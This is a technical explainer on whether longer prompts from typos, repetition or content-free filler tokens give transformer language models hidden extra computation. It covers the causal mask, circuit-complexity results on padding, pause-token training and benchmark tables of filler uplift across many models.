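# Input length as hidden extra computation in prompt perturbation experiments

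## How prompt length and computation are connected

Researchers often test a language model's reliability by adding typos to its prompts, repeating the question or inserting irrelevant sentences, and then checking whether the answers change. Most of these alterations also change the length of the input, and so the amount of computation, because a model does a roughly fixed amount of work for every piece of text it takes in. A misspelled word, for example, usually breaks into more pieces than a correct one, so a model could do better on a misspelled prompt because the typos give it more positions to compute in. Anthropic's small Haiku models once appeared to do so on a coding benchmark, but the experimenters traced the gain to the way their program graded the output. However, some recent models do answer more accurately when a prompt contains extra text that carries no information.

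### From text to answer

A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model processes as one position. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each model family has its own. A common word such as "sentence" may well have a single entry in it, but the misspelling "setnence" almost certainly does not, so the tokenizer has to build it from fragments, perhaps three. Token inflation is a rise in token count caused by a change to the text, such as this misspelling.

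Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After any layer, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. The stream works as a kind of memory for its position, and in large models it can be tens of thousands of numbers long.

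A layer has one part that processes each position separately and another, attention, that moves information from one token's residual stream into another's. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. How well one position's query matches another's key determines how much of the other's value the first position takes in. For a query *q*, the keys *K* and values *V* of all readable positions, and vectors of length *d*, the result is softmax(*qK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*, where softmax turns the matching scores into weights that sum to one.

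In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes how a mask enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight zero. What the model computes at the tenth token of a prompt therefore cannot depend on the fiftieth. This causal ordering is the most important feature of the architecture for judging whether extra tokens can help.

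Running a model has two phases, which Xiao and Zhu call prefilling and decoding. In prefilling, the model processes the whole prompt in a single forward pass, which is one trip through all its layers. It computes all the prompt's positions in parallel and stores their keys and values at each layer in the KV cache. Prefilling takes one pass however long the prompt is, and that pass also produces the first token of the reply. In decoding, the model generates the rest of the reply one token at a time, with another forward pass for each token. Each pass uses the cached keys and values and adds those of the newest token to the cache for later passes.

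Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. This complicates any study of prompt length, because a change to the prompt may also change how many tokens the model writes. Experimenters therefore often require no-CoT answering, in which the model must answer immediately. Greenblatt (2025) describes a typical set-up in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. The prompt begins with ten few-shot examples, which are solved problems that show the model what kind of reply to give. An instruction tells the model to reply with only the number. In some conditions, a line of filler tokens follows the test problem. These tokens are the same for every question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Where the provider allows it, Greenblatt also starts the model's reply with the word "Answer:", which leaves no room for reasoning. The filler line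 raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%.

Greenblatt points out that counting to 300 can add more than 300 tokens, because some tokenizers use extra tokens for the spaces. Filler "of length 100" or "a typo rate of 10%" can therefore mean quite different token counts in two experiments.

### Three meanings of "more computation"

People who say that a longer prompt lets a model "think longer" may mean that the model does more arithmetic in total, that it has more positions that can work on the question, or that it performs a longer chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Comparing a 100-token prompt with a 200-token prompt is enough to separate these meanings, using a model with, say, 60 layers and about 37 billion active parameters.

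The second figure comes from DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each token, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, so only the active parameters add to the computation for that token.

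Almost all of a transformer's parameters are in matrices, and multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. This gives the rule of thumb that a transformer performs two operations per active parameter per token, which *How To Scale Your Model* derives in detail in its chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. For the example model, that is 74 billion operations per token, or 7.4 trillion for the 100-token prompt and 14.8 trillion for the 200-token one. Comparing queries with keys takes additional arithmetic, which grows with the square of the prompt length but is negligible for short prompts. By the guide's formula, the ratio of this arithmetic to the matrix arithmetic is *T*/8*D*, where *T* is the number of tokens and *D* is the length of the residual stream. For 200 tokens and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, the ratio is 0.3%. The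 two amounts become equal only at about 65,000 tokens.

Doubling the length of a prompt doubles the arithmetic, whatever the added tokens are, but the amount of arithmetic is a poor guide to accuracy. For example, if the extra 100 tokens are a paragraph about gardening placed before a mathematics problem, the model uses 7.4 trillion operations to process text that is irrelevant to the problem.

A longer prompt gives the model more positions that can work on the question only if the extra tokens come after the question. The causal mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to it. Tokens between the question and the answer can attend to all of it, and the results of their computation can be stored in the KV cache for use at the answer position. Brauer and colleagues tested filler in both placements on four kinds of short problem, and accuracy rose only when the filler came after the question.

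One of their problems, adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, illustrates how an additional position might help. Neither lookup depends on the other, so one position can retrieve 74 while another retrieves 6 in the same layers, and a later layer can add the two numbers. The model may be able to do all this at a single position, but with more positions it has less to fit into each residual stream.

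Typos add tokens throughout the text, so a token count alone doesn't show how much of the extra computation can be applied to the question. In a forty-word question, a token added in the fifth word can draw on only the first few words, while one added in the last word can draw on almost the whole question. If the experimenter also misspells the few-shot examples, the tokens added there come before the question, so the computation at those positions can't use it. If the question comes first and a long document follows, the computation at tokens added by typos in the document can use the whole question.

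A longer prompt does not lengthen the chain of dependent steps a model can carry out. Another problem from Brauer and colleagues names the Indian state of Haryana and asks which letter its capital's name ends with. The model must find the city, Chandigarh, before it can find the letter, however many positions it processes in parallel. Dependent steps use up layers because a position in one layer reads only what the lower layers have left in the cache, so each move to a later position is also a move to a higher layer. In the example model, the longest route from any prompt token to the first token of the answer crosses 60 layers, whether the prompt has 100, 200 or 20,000 tokens. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer input as widening the computation without deepening it. Two steps fit comfortably into 60 layers, but the limit matters for problems with long sequences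 of steps.

Generating tokens lets a model apply more layers in sequence than a single forward pass allows. When the model writes a token, it condenses the outcome of all 60 layers into a word or part of a word, and that token enters the next forward pass at the bottom layer. If the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the answer comes from the 101st pass, after a chain of up to 6,060 layers. The amount of arithmetic is still about the same as for the 200-token prompt, since the model processes 200 positions in both cases.

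| Set-up | Operations | Added positions that can read the whole question | Longest chain of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompt, immediate answer | 7.4 trillion | none | 60 |
| 200-token prompt, immediate answer | 14.8 trillion | 0 to 100, depending on placement | 60 |
| 100-token prompt, 100 generated tokens, then the answer | 14.8 trillion | 100 | 6,060 |

The last row holds only if the generated tokens carry information. A model that writes a hundred dots also makes a hundred extra passes, but the dots carry no results from the top of the stack back to the bottom. He and colleagues prove more generally that if reasoning is replaced with text that doesn't depend on its content, the model can do no better than a fixed number of passes allows.

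Counting layers is also a slightly crude way to measure depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations that have to happen one after another. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, its upper bound is 11,322 + 20·log₂*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. Going from 100 tokens to 200 adds 20 steps to a bound of about 11,455, less than 0.2%, because attention has to sum over more positions. It is therefore very slightly too strong to say that a longer prompt never makes the computation deeper, though the difference should not matter in practice. Recurrent layers, which pass a running state from each token to the next, are a more serious exception. For these layers, the paper's bound grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so in a model that contains them, a longer prompt could in principle mean a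 longer chain of dependent steps.

### The argument against a perturbation result

A prompt perturbation is a deliberate change to a prompt that leaves the task the same. Researchers usually measure its effect by running a model on questions with known answers, once with the original prompts and once with altered ones, and comparing the two accuracies. If accuracy falls from 70% to 67% when the prompts contain typos, they would naturally report that typos lowered accuracy by three percentage points.

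That reading is justified only if nothing else important changed. A confound is a second factor that changes together with the one under study, so the result cannot be credited to either alone. Token count may be one here. Suppose the misspelling lowers the score by five points and the extra token positions raise it by two. The experimenter measures a loss of three points and concludes that the model copes with misspelling better than it does. An ordinary-looking result like this is probably more dangerous than a surprising gain, because nobody looks for an explanation. Prompt repetition, which gives the model the question or the whole prompt two or more times, raises a similar problem when scores improve, because the gain might come from a second reading of the words or merely from the extra positions that the second copy adds.

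For token count to distort a particular experiment in this way, four things have to be true of it.

1. The perturbation adds tokens.
2. The added tokens sit where they can serve the answer.
3. The model uses them.
4. The gain is large enough to change how the result is read.

An experimenter can check the first by counting tokens with the tested model's tokenizer, and it does not always hold. A typo that deletes letters from a word already split into several tokens may leave the count unchanged or even lower it, and tokenizers from two model families can give different counts for the same misspelled sentence. The second follows from the causal ordering and the layout of the prompt, and an experimenter can often settle it by inspection.

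Inspecting a prompt cannot show whether a model uses the extra token positions for computation. Those positions could hold useful intermediate work, but the model may not have learned to put any there. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reviewed evidence that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it, but several later models do. The same perturbed prompts might therefore be harmless in a study from 2023 and confounded in one from 2026, solely because the model changed.

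As for the fourth premise, Opus 4.5 gained its six points from counting to 300, whereas a few misspellings in a short question add only a few tokens. The model presumably also has to use some of the computation on those tokens to recover the intended word from the fragments. The importance of any gain depends on the study's claim. Two points would hardly matter to a study that reports a loss of twenty, but they could overturn a finding that typos make no difference.

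## What extra tokens allow a transformer to compute in theory

A row of dots carries no information about a question, but a model can use the dots' positions as working space for intermediate results. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues designed a task that a small transformer solves perfectly with this extra space but only slightly better than chance without it.

### Checking every pair at once

The task, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero modulo 10, meaning that their sum ends in 0, as it does for 2, 3 and 5. To make the task harder, Pfau and colleagues used items of several digits and added each digit place separately, without carrying. One of their examples lists 05, 75, 22 and 13. The answer is "True" because the first digits of the last three items add up to 10 (7 + 2 + 1), and so do their second digits (5 + 2 + 3).

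Testing the triples one by one soon takes a lot of computation, because a list of four items has only 4 triples but a list of twelve has 220. An attention layer also relates positions only two at a time. It takes less computation to add up each pair and then look for a single item that would bring the sum to 00.

| Pair | Sum | Item needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 70 | 30 | no |
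| A + C | 27 | 83 | no |
| A + D | 18 | 92 | no |
| B + C | 97 | 13 | yes, D |
| B + D | 88 | 22 | yes, C |
| C + D | 35 | 75 | yes, B |

No row of this table depends on another, so six dots after the list can handle the six rows in parallel. In one layer, each dot attends to its two items and adds them. In the next, it attends to the whole list and checks for the missing item. The answer position then attends to all the dots and outputs "True" if any of them holds a match. The dots are identical as text, so only a dot's position in the input determines which pair it handles. A list of twelve items has 66 pairs, so it needs 66 dots but no more layers.

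Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer, 34-million-parameter version of Llama from scratch on ten million lists of three-digit items. When lists had six items, the model could learn the task with or without dots. When they had twelve, it scored 100% with dots and 66% without, even though the model without dots was trained for 25 passes over its data instead of 5.

To confirm that the model did useful computation at the dots, they froze all of the trained model except its final attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% when the layer had access to 60% of them. This is about what the pairwise method predicts, because the prompts contained roughly *n*² dots for *n* items, which form only about *n*²/2 pairs. On an easier version of the task, which a model can solve without any dots, 2% of the dots were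 enough for a perfect score.

Their other task is closer to prompt repetition. The model has to count the pairs that add up to zero, but the experimenters first shift every digit by a hidden amount, and only the last token of the input reveals which set of shifts they used. Because of the causal mask, no position in the list can see that token, so none can start computing the real sums. The extra tokens were mostly a second copy of the shifted list, placed after the revealing token. With the copy, the best of five runs scored 93.6%, against 78.7% without it. Writing out the unshifted list as a chain of thought gave 95.1%, so the copy gave nearly all the benefit of written reasoning.

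Both results required more than adding tokens and training. For 3SUM, half of the training examples had the pair sums written out where the other half had dots, which showed the model what to compute at each position. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, with lists of fourteen items, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. They also tried replacing the pair sums with a more natural kind of reasoning, in which the model checks the first digits of a triple and moves on to the next digits only if the first ones add up to zero. Each step depends on the result of an earlier one, so the model cannot use the dots to do the steps in parallel. In eight of nine runs, the model learned nothing from this reasoning that it could apply to dots, and in the ninth it barely used them.

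Most reasoning in ordinary text is presumably of this dependent kind, which would explain why models of the time gained nothing from filler. Pfau and colleagues left open whether text contains enough parallel reasoning for larger models to learn to use filler. Later models such as Claude Opus 4.5 do gain from it, which suggests that large-scale training can teach this skill.

### Training with pause tokens

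In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) had already tried to teach language models to use extra positions, using ordinary text instead of an artificial task. They added a pause token to the vocabulary, a dummy token with its own learned vector, and ignored the model's predictions until it had processed the last pause. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict general text, they inserted pauses at random so that they made up 10% of each sequence. During fine-tuning, when a model learns a particular task, they put 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer, and they kept the same number when they tested the model.

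A one-billion-parameter model with pauses in both stages beat an ordinarily trained one on eight of nine tasks. The gain was 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, and 8 points on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. A smaller, 130-million-parameter model gained on six tasks. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of pauses, since Goyal and colleagues report the better of the two pause lengths for each task. On the other hand, they tuned the training settings for the ordinary model and reused them for the others.

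Adding pauses only in fine-tuning helped much less. About five tasks improved, by smaller amounts, and performance on GSM8k got worse. Adding pauses only in pretraining brought clear gains on just two tasks, so most of the benefit must come from computation at the pauses when the model answers, rather than from a general improvement in the model. When Goyal and colleagues gave the ordinary model 10 or 50 full stops instead of pauses, its performance did not improve. They guess that standard pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, which leaves it unable to use a delay.

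The best number of pauses depended on the task. Ten were best for GSM8k, where the gain disappeared with fifty, but ten were too few for SQuAD. Vennam, Valente and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, found only marginal gains from a similar dummy token, always smaller than those from chain of thought. They suspect that the model gets a noisy training signal because all the dummy tokens share one vector. That can't be the whole explanation, since the pause token of Goyal and colleagues also has a single vector and still produced gains.

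### Circuits as a measure of what padding adds

The results of these experiments depend on the weights that training happened to produce. Theorists have also worked out what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights. They do this by comparing it with a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates that takes a string of bits and outputs one bit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and its size is the total number of gates. Depth corresponds roughly to a transformer's number of layers, and size to the amount of work it can do in parallel.

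AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Constant depth means that the depth stays the same however long the input is. Polynomial size means that the size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*². Each gate can take any number of inputs, so checking whether a string contains a 1 is in AC0 because a single OR gate can do it. TC0 has the same limits but also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1, so its circuits can count.

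Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is the standard example of a problem that is in TC0 but not in AC0. A threshold circuit can solve it with one gate that detects at least one 1, another that detects at least two, and so on up to *n*, the length of the string. The circuit then alternately adds and subtracts the gates' outputs. A string with three 1s gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means odd, and a string with four gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, which means even.

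London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, studied transformers with a fixed number of layers, a residual stream whose width grows with the logarithm of the input length, and a polynomial number of pause tokens. They proved that these transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC0 if they store each number with a constant number of bits, and exactly those in TC0 if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length.

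The proof that the padded model can solve every problem in the class works by building the circuit inside the transformer. Each gate and each wire gets its own pause token. The positional encodings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the input, record how the gates connect. One transformer layer copies the gates' outputs to the wire tokens, and the next combines them at the gate tokens, so two transformer layers simulate one layer of the circuit.

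The equivalences alone do not show that pauses let a transformer solve more problems, but London and Kanade proved that they do at constant precision. A circuit whose size is some fixed power of *n* can simulate a transformer without pauses, and AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits. This proof allows a separately designed model for every input length. If one simple procedure has to generate all the models, the proven gap is narrower. It holds between models of the same fixed depth, and the number of pauses has to be quasi-polynomial, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. At logarithmic precision, London and Kanade could not prove any gap because they would have needed results on the limits of threshold circuits that nobody had proved.

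To test that case, they trained a two-layer transformer on the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits. With the final answer as the only training signal, no version beat chance at any length. They therefore added hints by also training the model to predict, at each pause token, one of the threshold values from the circuit above, such as whether the string contained at least five 1s. With these hints and one pause per bit, the model learned parity on much longer strings than it otherwise could. Without pauses, its accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits.

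Much of this benefit probably comes from getting around the causal mask. Without pauses, only the last token can attend to the whole string. When London and Kanade removed the mask instead of adding pauses, the model stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, though the model with pauses did even better. The comparison with the ordinary causal model is not quite clean, because that model's earlier tokens cannot see the whole string. It therefore could not receive the same hints and had to learn from the parity of the string so far.

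### Width without depth

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, also arrived at TC0, but by relating the amount of padding to the form of the problem. They express a problem as a logical formula whose variables stand for positions in the input. For 3SUM, the formula is true if there are three positions whose items add up to zero. For an input of *n* items and a formula with *k* variables, their construction appends *n*ᵏ blank tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables, and evaluates the formula for all the assignments in parallel. It follows that fixed-depth transformers with polynomial padding can solve exactly the problems in TC0. For 3SUM with twelve items, this general method would take 1,728 tokens, while the pairwise method needs only 66.

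Pfau and colleagues had already pointed out that a polynomial amount of filler cannot take a transformer beyond TC0, because the filler enlarges the equivalent circuit without making it deeper. Theorists believe that some problems with long chains of dependent steps are outside TC0, such as following a ball under a row of cups through a long series of shuffles, where the effect of each shuffle depends on where the ball already is. If they are right, no polynomial amount of padding lets a fixed transformer solve such a problem at every length.

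A transformer can also get more depth by looping, which means running the same block of layers several times before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with polynomial padding and a number of loops that grows as (log *n*)ᵈ, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class for threshold circuits whose depth grows at the same rate. For example, looping lets a padded transformer decide whether a route exists between two stations in a network. The model uses the padding to record which pairs of stations are within one step of each other, then doubles that distance with each round of looping, so it can cover a network of a thousand stations in about ten rounds.

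Some arguments for looping also rely on extra token positions. *Looped Transformers*, a survey (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), describes a construction that reproduces *m* steps of a chain of thought in *m* loops, but the construction also needs *m* additional token positions and a wider residual stream.

With padding, models that mix attention with recurrent layers can solve every problem in a class called NC1, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026). NC1 allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, and it includes the shuffled-cups problem. The same padding could therefore help a hybrid more than it helps a pure transformer.

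All these proofs simplify the transformer in some way. Merrill and Sabharwal, for example, analyse a version of attention that uses only the best-matching positions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these simplifications affect the result. With polynomial padding, neither the kind of attention nor the width of the residual stream changes the result, provided that each position has enough bits to tell all the positions apart (about ten bits for a thousand positions). The result does depend on depth and on numerical precision, which determines whether the complexity class is AC0 or TC0.

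This makes it more plausible that the theorems describe real models, but Svete and colleagues note that their proofs assume fixed-point arithmetic and may not carry over to the floating-point numbers that most deployed models use. They also note that, for models generated by one simple procedure, it is still a conjecture that a transformer of realistic size needs the padding to reach all of AC0 or TC0.

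### From a theorem to a prompt

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) measured how often training fails by training small transformers without padding on 19 tasks. If membership of TC0 were enough for a task to be learned, the models should have learned 17 of them. That prediction was correct for only 10 of the 19. The models failed to learn parity even for strings of eight bits. After training on 65,536 examples, they scored between 50% and 59% on the training data, so they had not memorised the answers. On another task, deciding whether a network contains a particular link, the models failed until Altabaa and colleagues trained them to label every link as well as give the final answer. The 3SUM and parity experiments also succeeded only with detailed training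 signals of this kind.

The theorems also use far more padding than a few typos would add. For a question of 40 tokens, *n*² is 1,600 and *n*³ is 64,000, while a handful of misspellings might add ten tokens. Ten tokens could still help, because the theorems cover every problem in a class at every input length, and a particular question may need much less padding. Ten pauses were enough to help on GSM8k, after suitable training. Svete and colleagues point out that existing constructions do not establish the minimum padding for a given problem, so we cannot estimate from the theory how much ten tokens would help.

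Tokens from typos are also a poor match for the blank tokens in the proofs. A blank token comes after the whole input, and its position alone determines which gate or which pair it handles.

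## Do content-free filler tokens raise accuracy?

Some recent language models answer more accurately when filler tokens follow the question, even without the special training that Pfau and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues gave their models. The uplift, meaning the gain in accuracy over the same model without filler tokens, is about 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 on arithmetic. Most older models and many current ones show no uplift.

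The first tests found that filler tokens did not raise accuracy. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested whether written reasoning helps a model through its content or merely by giving it more tokens to process before it answers. The paper replaced the reasoning with a string of dots, and the model was no more accurate than when it answered immediately.

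In an informal test on an online forum in the same year, filler mostly failed to help models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though GPT-4 seemed to improve on GSM8k. One forum reader thought that GPT-4 might be just large enough to have learned to use filler during pretraining. Another objected that Claude was nearly as capable and gained nothing, so the threshold would have to lie in the narrow gap between the two. GPT-4's apparent gain may have been due to chance. When Greenblatt tested it on two other sets of problems in 2025, filler changed its accuracy by less than half a point on each.

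### Tests on arithmetic and competition problems

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt tested 17 models with filler tokens. One problem set is computer-generated arithmetic with five to seven operations on integers from −99 to 99. For example, (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)) = 2,034, where // means division rounded down to a whole number.

The other set has 907 mostly easy competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school contest, and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105). Greenblatt avoided better-known collections because Opus 4.5 could answer 80% to 90% of their problems immediately and its success was unrelated to their difficulty, which suggests it had memorised the answers.

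As described earlier, the prompts contained ten solved examples and required an immediate answer. In the filler condition, Greenblatt varied how high the number sequence went and told the model that the numbers were there to give it extra space. In the repeat condition, Greenblatt included the problem up to 40 times in total and labelled each copy as a repeat.

Greenblatt used paired tests, which compare a model's results with and without filler on each problem instead of comparing two overall percentages. A model tends to get the same problems right in both conditions, so pairing removes most of the noise. Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% on the competition problems without filler and 51.0% with it. If these scores came from two unrelated sets of 907 problems, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance would be about 1 in 75. In the paired test, the probability is about 1 in 2.5 million.

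On arithmetic, accuracy changed with the amount of filler as follows.

| Filler | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 3.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 36.8% | 8.0% | 15.8% |
| Counting to 30 | 51.2% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 41.3% | 10.2% | 16.0% |
| Counting to 100 | 52.2% | 58.7% | 35.0% | 42.5% | 9.2% | 14.3% |
| Counting to 300 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 33.2% | 42.3% | 8.5% | 14.5% |
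| Counting to 1,000 | 55.0% | 55.5% | 33.0% | 39.2% | 8.8% | 11.0% |

Opus 4.5 gets four fifths of its largest gain from counting to 30. Its accuracy peaks at 100 and is about three points lower at 1,000. These percentages appear to come from a subset of 600 problems, so a difference of a point or two between neighbouring rows may be noise. On the competition problems, the accuracy of Opus 4.5 varies less with the length of the count. It scores 49.0% when it counts to 30, 51.5% at 1,000 and 50.2% at 3,000. The kind of filler hardly mattered there. Rows of dots gave 50%, and 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text gave 51%.

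Only five of the 17 models clearly gained from filler on arithmetic: the four Opus and Sonnet models in the table and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 43.2% to 56.8%. Eleven showed no clear change: three small Haiku models from Anthropic, six OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5.2 each gained about two points on the competition problems, but chance alone would produce such a gain in 3% to 5% of tests, so roughly one of the 17 models would be expected to show one even if filler had no effect.

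The remaining model, Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 53.2% to 31.8% on arithmetic when the filler was counting to 100, but rose to 68.3% when the problem appeared ten times. On the competition problems, it gained about seven points from either repetition or counting to 300. Since the longer filler helped there, the arithmetic drop more likely comes from the testing method than from filler harming the model's arithmetic. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* that users cannot switch off this model's reasoning. Greenblatt therefore started its reply artificially and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The Gemini models reasoned much more often with some amounts of filler or repetition, which alone would lower the score.

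Repetition helped more models than counting did. With two copies of each arithmetic problem instead of one, Opus 4.5 rose from 46.2% to 55.1%. It reached 60.4% with ten copies and stayed level up to 40 copies. A second copy of an expression adds perhaps 40 tokens, and the nine-point gain is close to what Opus 4.5 gets from counting to 30, so for this model the repeated words seem to add little beyond the extra positions. GPT-5.2, by contrast, rose from 25.0% to 33.3% with ten copies but only to 26.2% with counting to 100. Qwen3 235B gained four points on the competition problems from five copies and one point from filler. Greenblatt did not match the two conditions for token count, but GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 both got plenty of filler, so a shortage of tokens is a poor explanation for these differences. The two models probably gain something from reading the problem again.

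A reader of the study suggested that the model might have answered more carefully because the prompt described the filler as extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems, using counting to 300 as filler. Accuracy was 51.1% with the usual wording, 50.4% without the explanation, and 51.1% when the instructions called the numbers "distractor tokens". When the instructions mentioned filler but none followed, accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as with an ordinary prompt. The tokens themselves therefore produce nearly all of the gain.

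### Questions that chain facts together

Both sets of problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt could not rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* is a useful check because its questions depend mainly on recalling facts. A two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 before it can find radon. A three-hop question asks on what day of the month the winner of a particular year's Nobel Prize in Literature was born, and gives the year as 1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum. That number is 57, so the winner is Albert Camus and the answer is 7. Greenblatt designed the questions so that guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

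| Model and question | No filler | Counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% |
| Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% |
| Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% |

The gains for Gemini may partly reflect changes in how often it reasoned, since a response with reasoning counted as wrong here too. There is also a small risk that some answers given with reasoning counted as correct, because the service Greenblatt used to reach the model may sometimes have failed to pass its reasoning on. Neither problem applies to Opus 4, whose accuracy on two-hop questions nearly doubled.

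This is a little surprising, because each hop depends on the one before and filler doesn't let the model perform more steps in sequence. Two or three lookups may already fit within the model's layers but often fail, and extra positions may give each lookup more chances to succeed. Every model stayed at or near chance on four-hop questions, as expected if the number of layers were the limit.

In a related experiment, repeating the question raised accuracy, but the gain is harder to attribute to extra computation. Each question asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. In a zero-shot prompt, meaning one without solved examples, Opus 4.5 answered 64.7% correctly. Showing it each question five times raised this to 84.7%, and adding ten examples to the five copies raised it only to 85.7%. Greenblatt did not know why repetition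 could replace the examples. A longer prompt can apparently provide some of what the model would learn about the task from examples, so a gain in a zero-shot experiment is weaker evidence of extra computation.

### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, varied the filler more widely. Their 17 types included counting, Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, lists of animals and fruits, random tokens and repetitions of the word "pause". They used each model's tokenizer to give every type about the same number of tokens. The filler came after the question, at the start of the model's reply, and also appeared in the solved examples. Within each task, every setting used the same 1,000 problems.

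Their arithmetic task closely follows Greenblatt's, and another task is multiplying two four-digit numbers. They tested 13 models on both, with ten examples and the numbers from 1 to 100 (about 200 tokens) as filler.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
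| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
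| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

The arithmetic result for Opus 4.5 is very close to that of Greenblatt, who found a gain of 11.9 points from counting to 100. Qwen3-235B gained nothing on arithmetic in either study. With 1,000 problems and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a single score is about 1.6 points, so changes of two or three points in either direction are weak evidence.

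None of the seven open-weight models from DeepSeek V3.2 down clearly gained on arithmetic, but four of them gained between three and seven points on multiplication. The structure of the tasks may explain this. A model can work out the digit-by-digit products of two four-digit numbers in parallel across token positions and then add them, whereas in a nested expression it must finish the inner brackets first. Brauer and colleagues, who used shorter problems, also found gains in open-weight models. Adding 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy on sums of two facts from 27.3% to 35.6%.

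Baherwani and colleagues repeated two of the earlier checks on Opus 4.5, using the word "pause" as filler. Filler after the question raised accuracy by 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. Filler before the question raised accuracy by 1.6 points on one task and lowered it by 1.6 on the other. Removing the sentence that announced the filler made no difference on multiplication and lowered arithmetic accuracy by less than a point. Accuracy was slightly higher still when the model wrote the filler itself.

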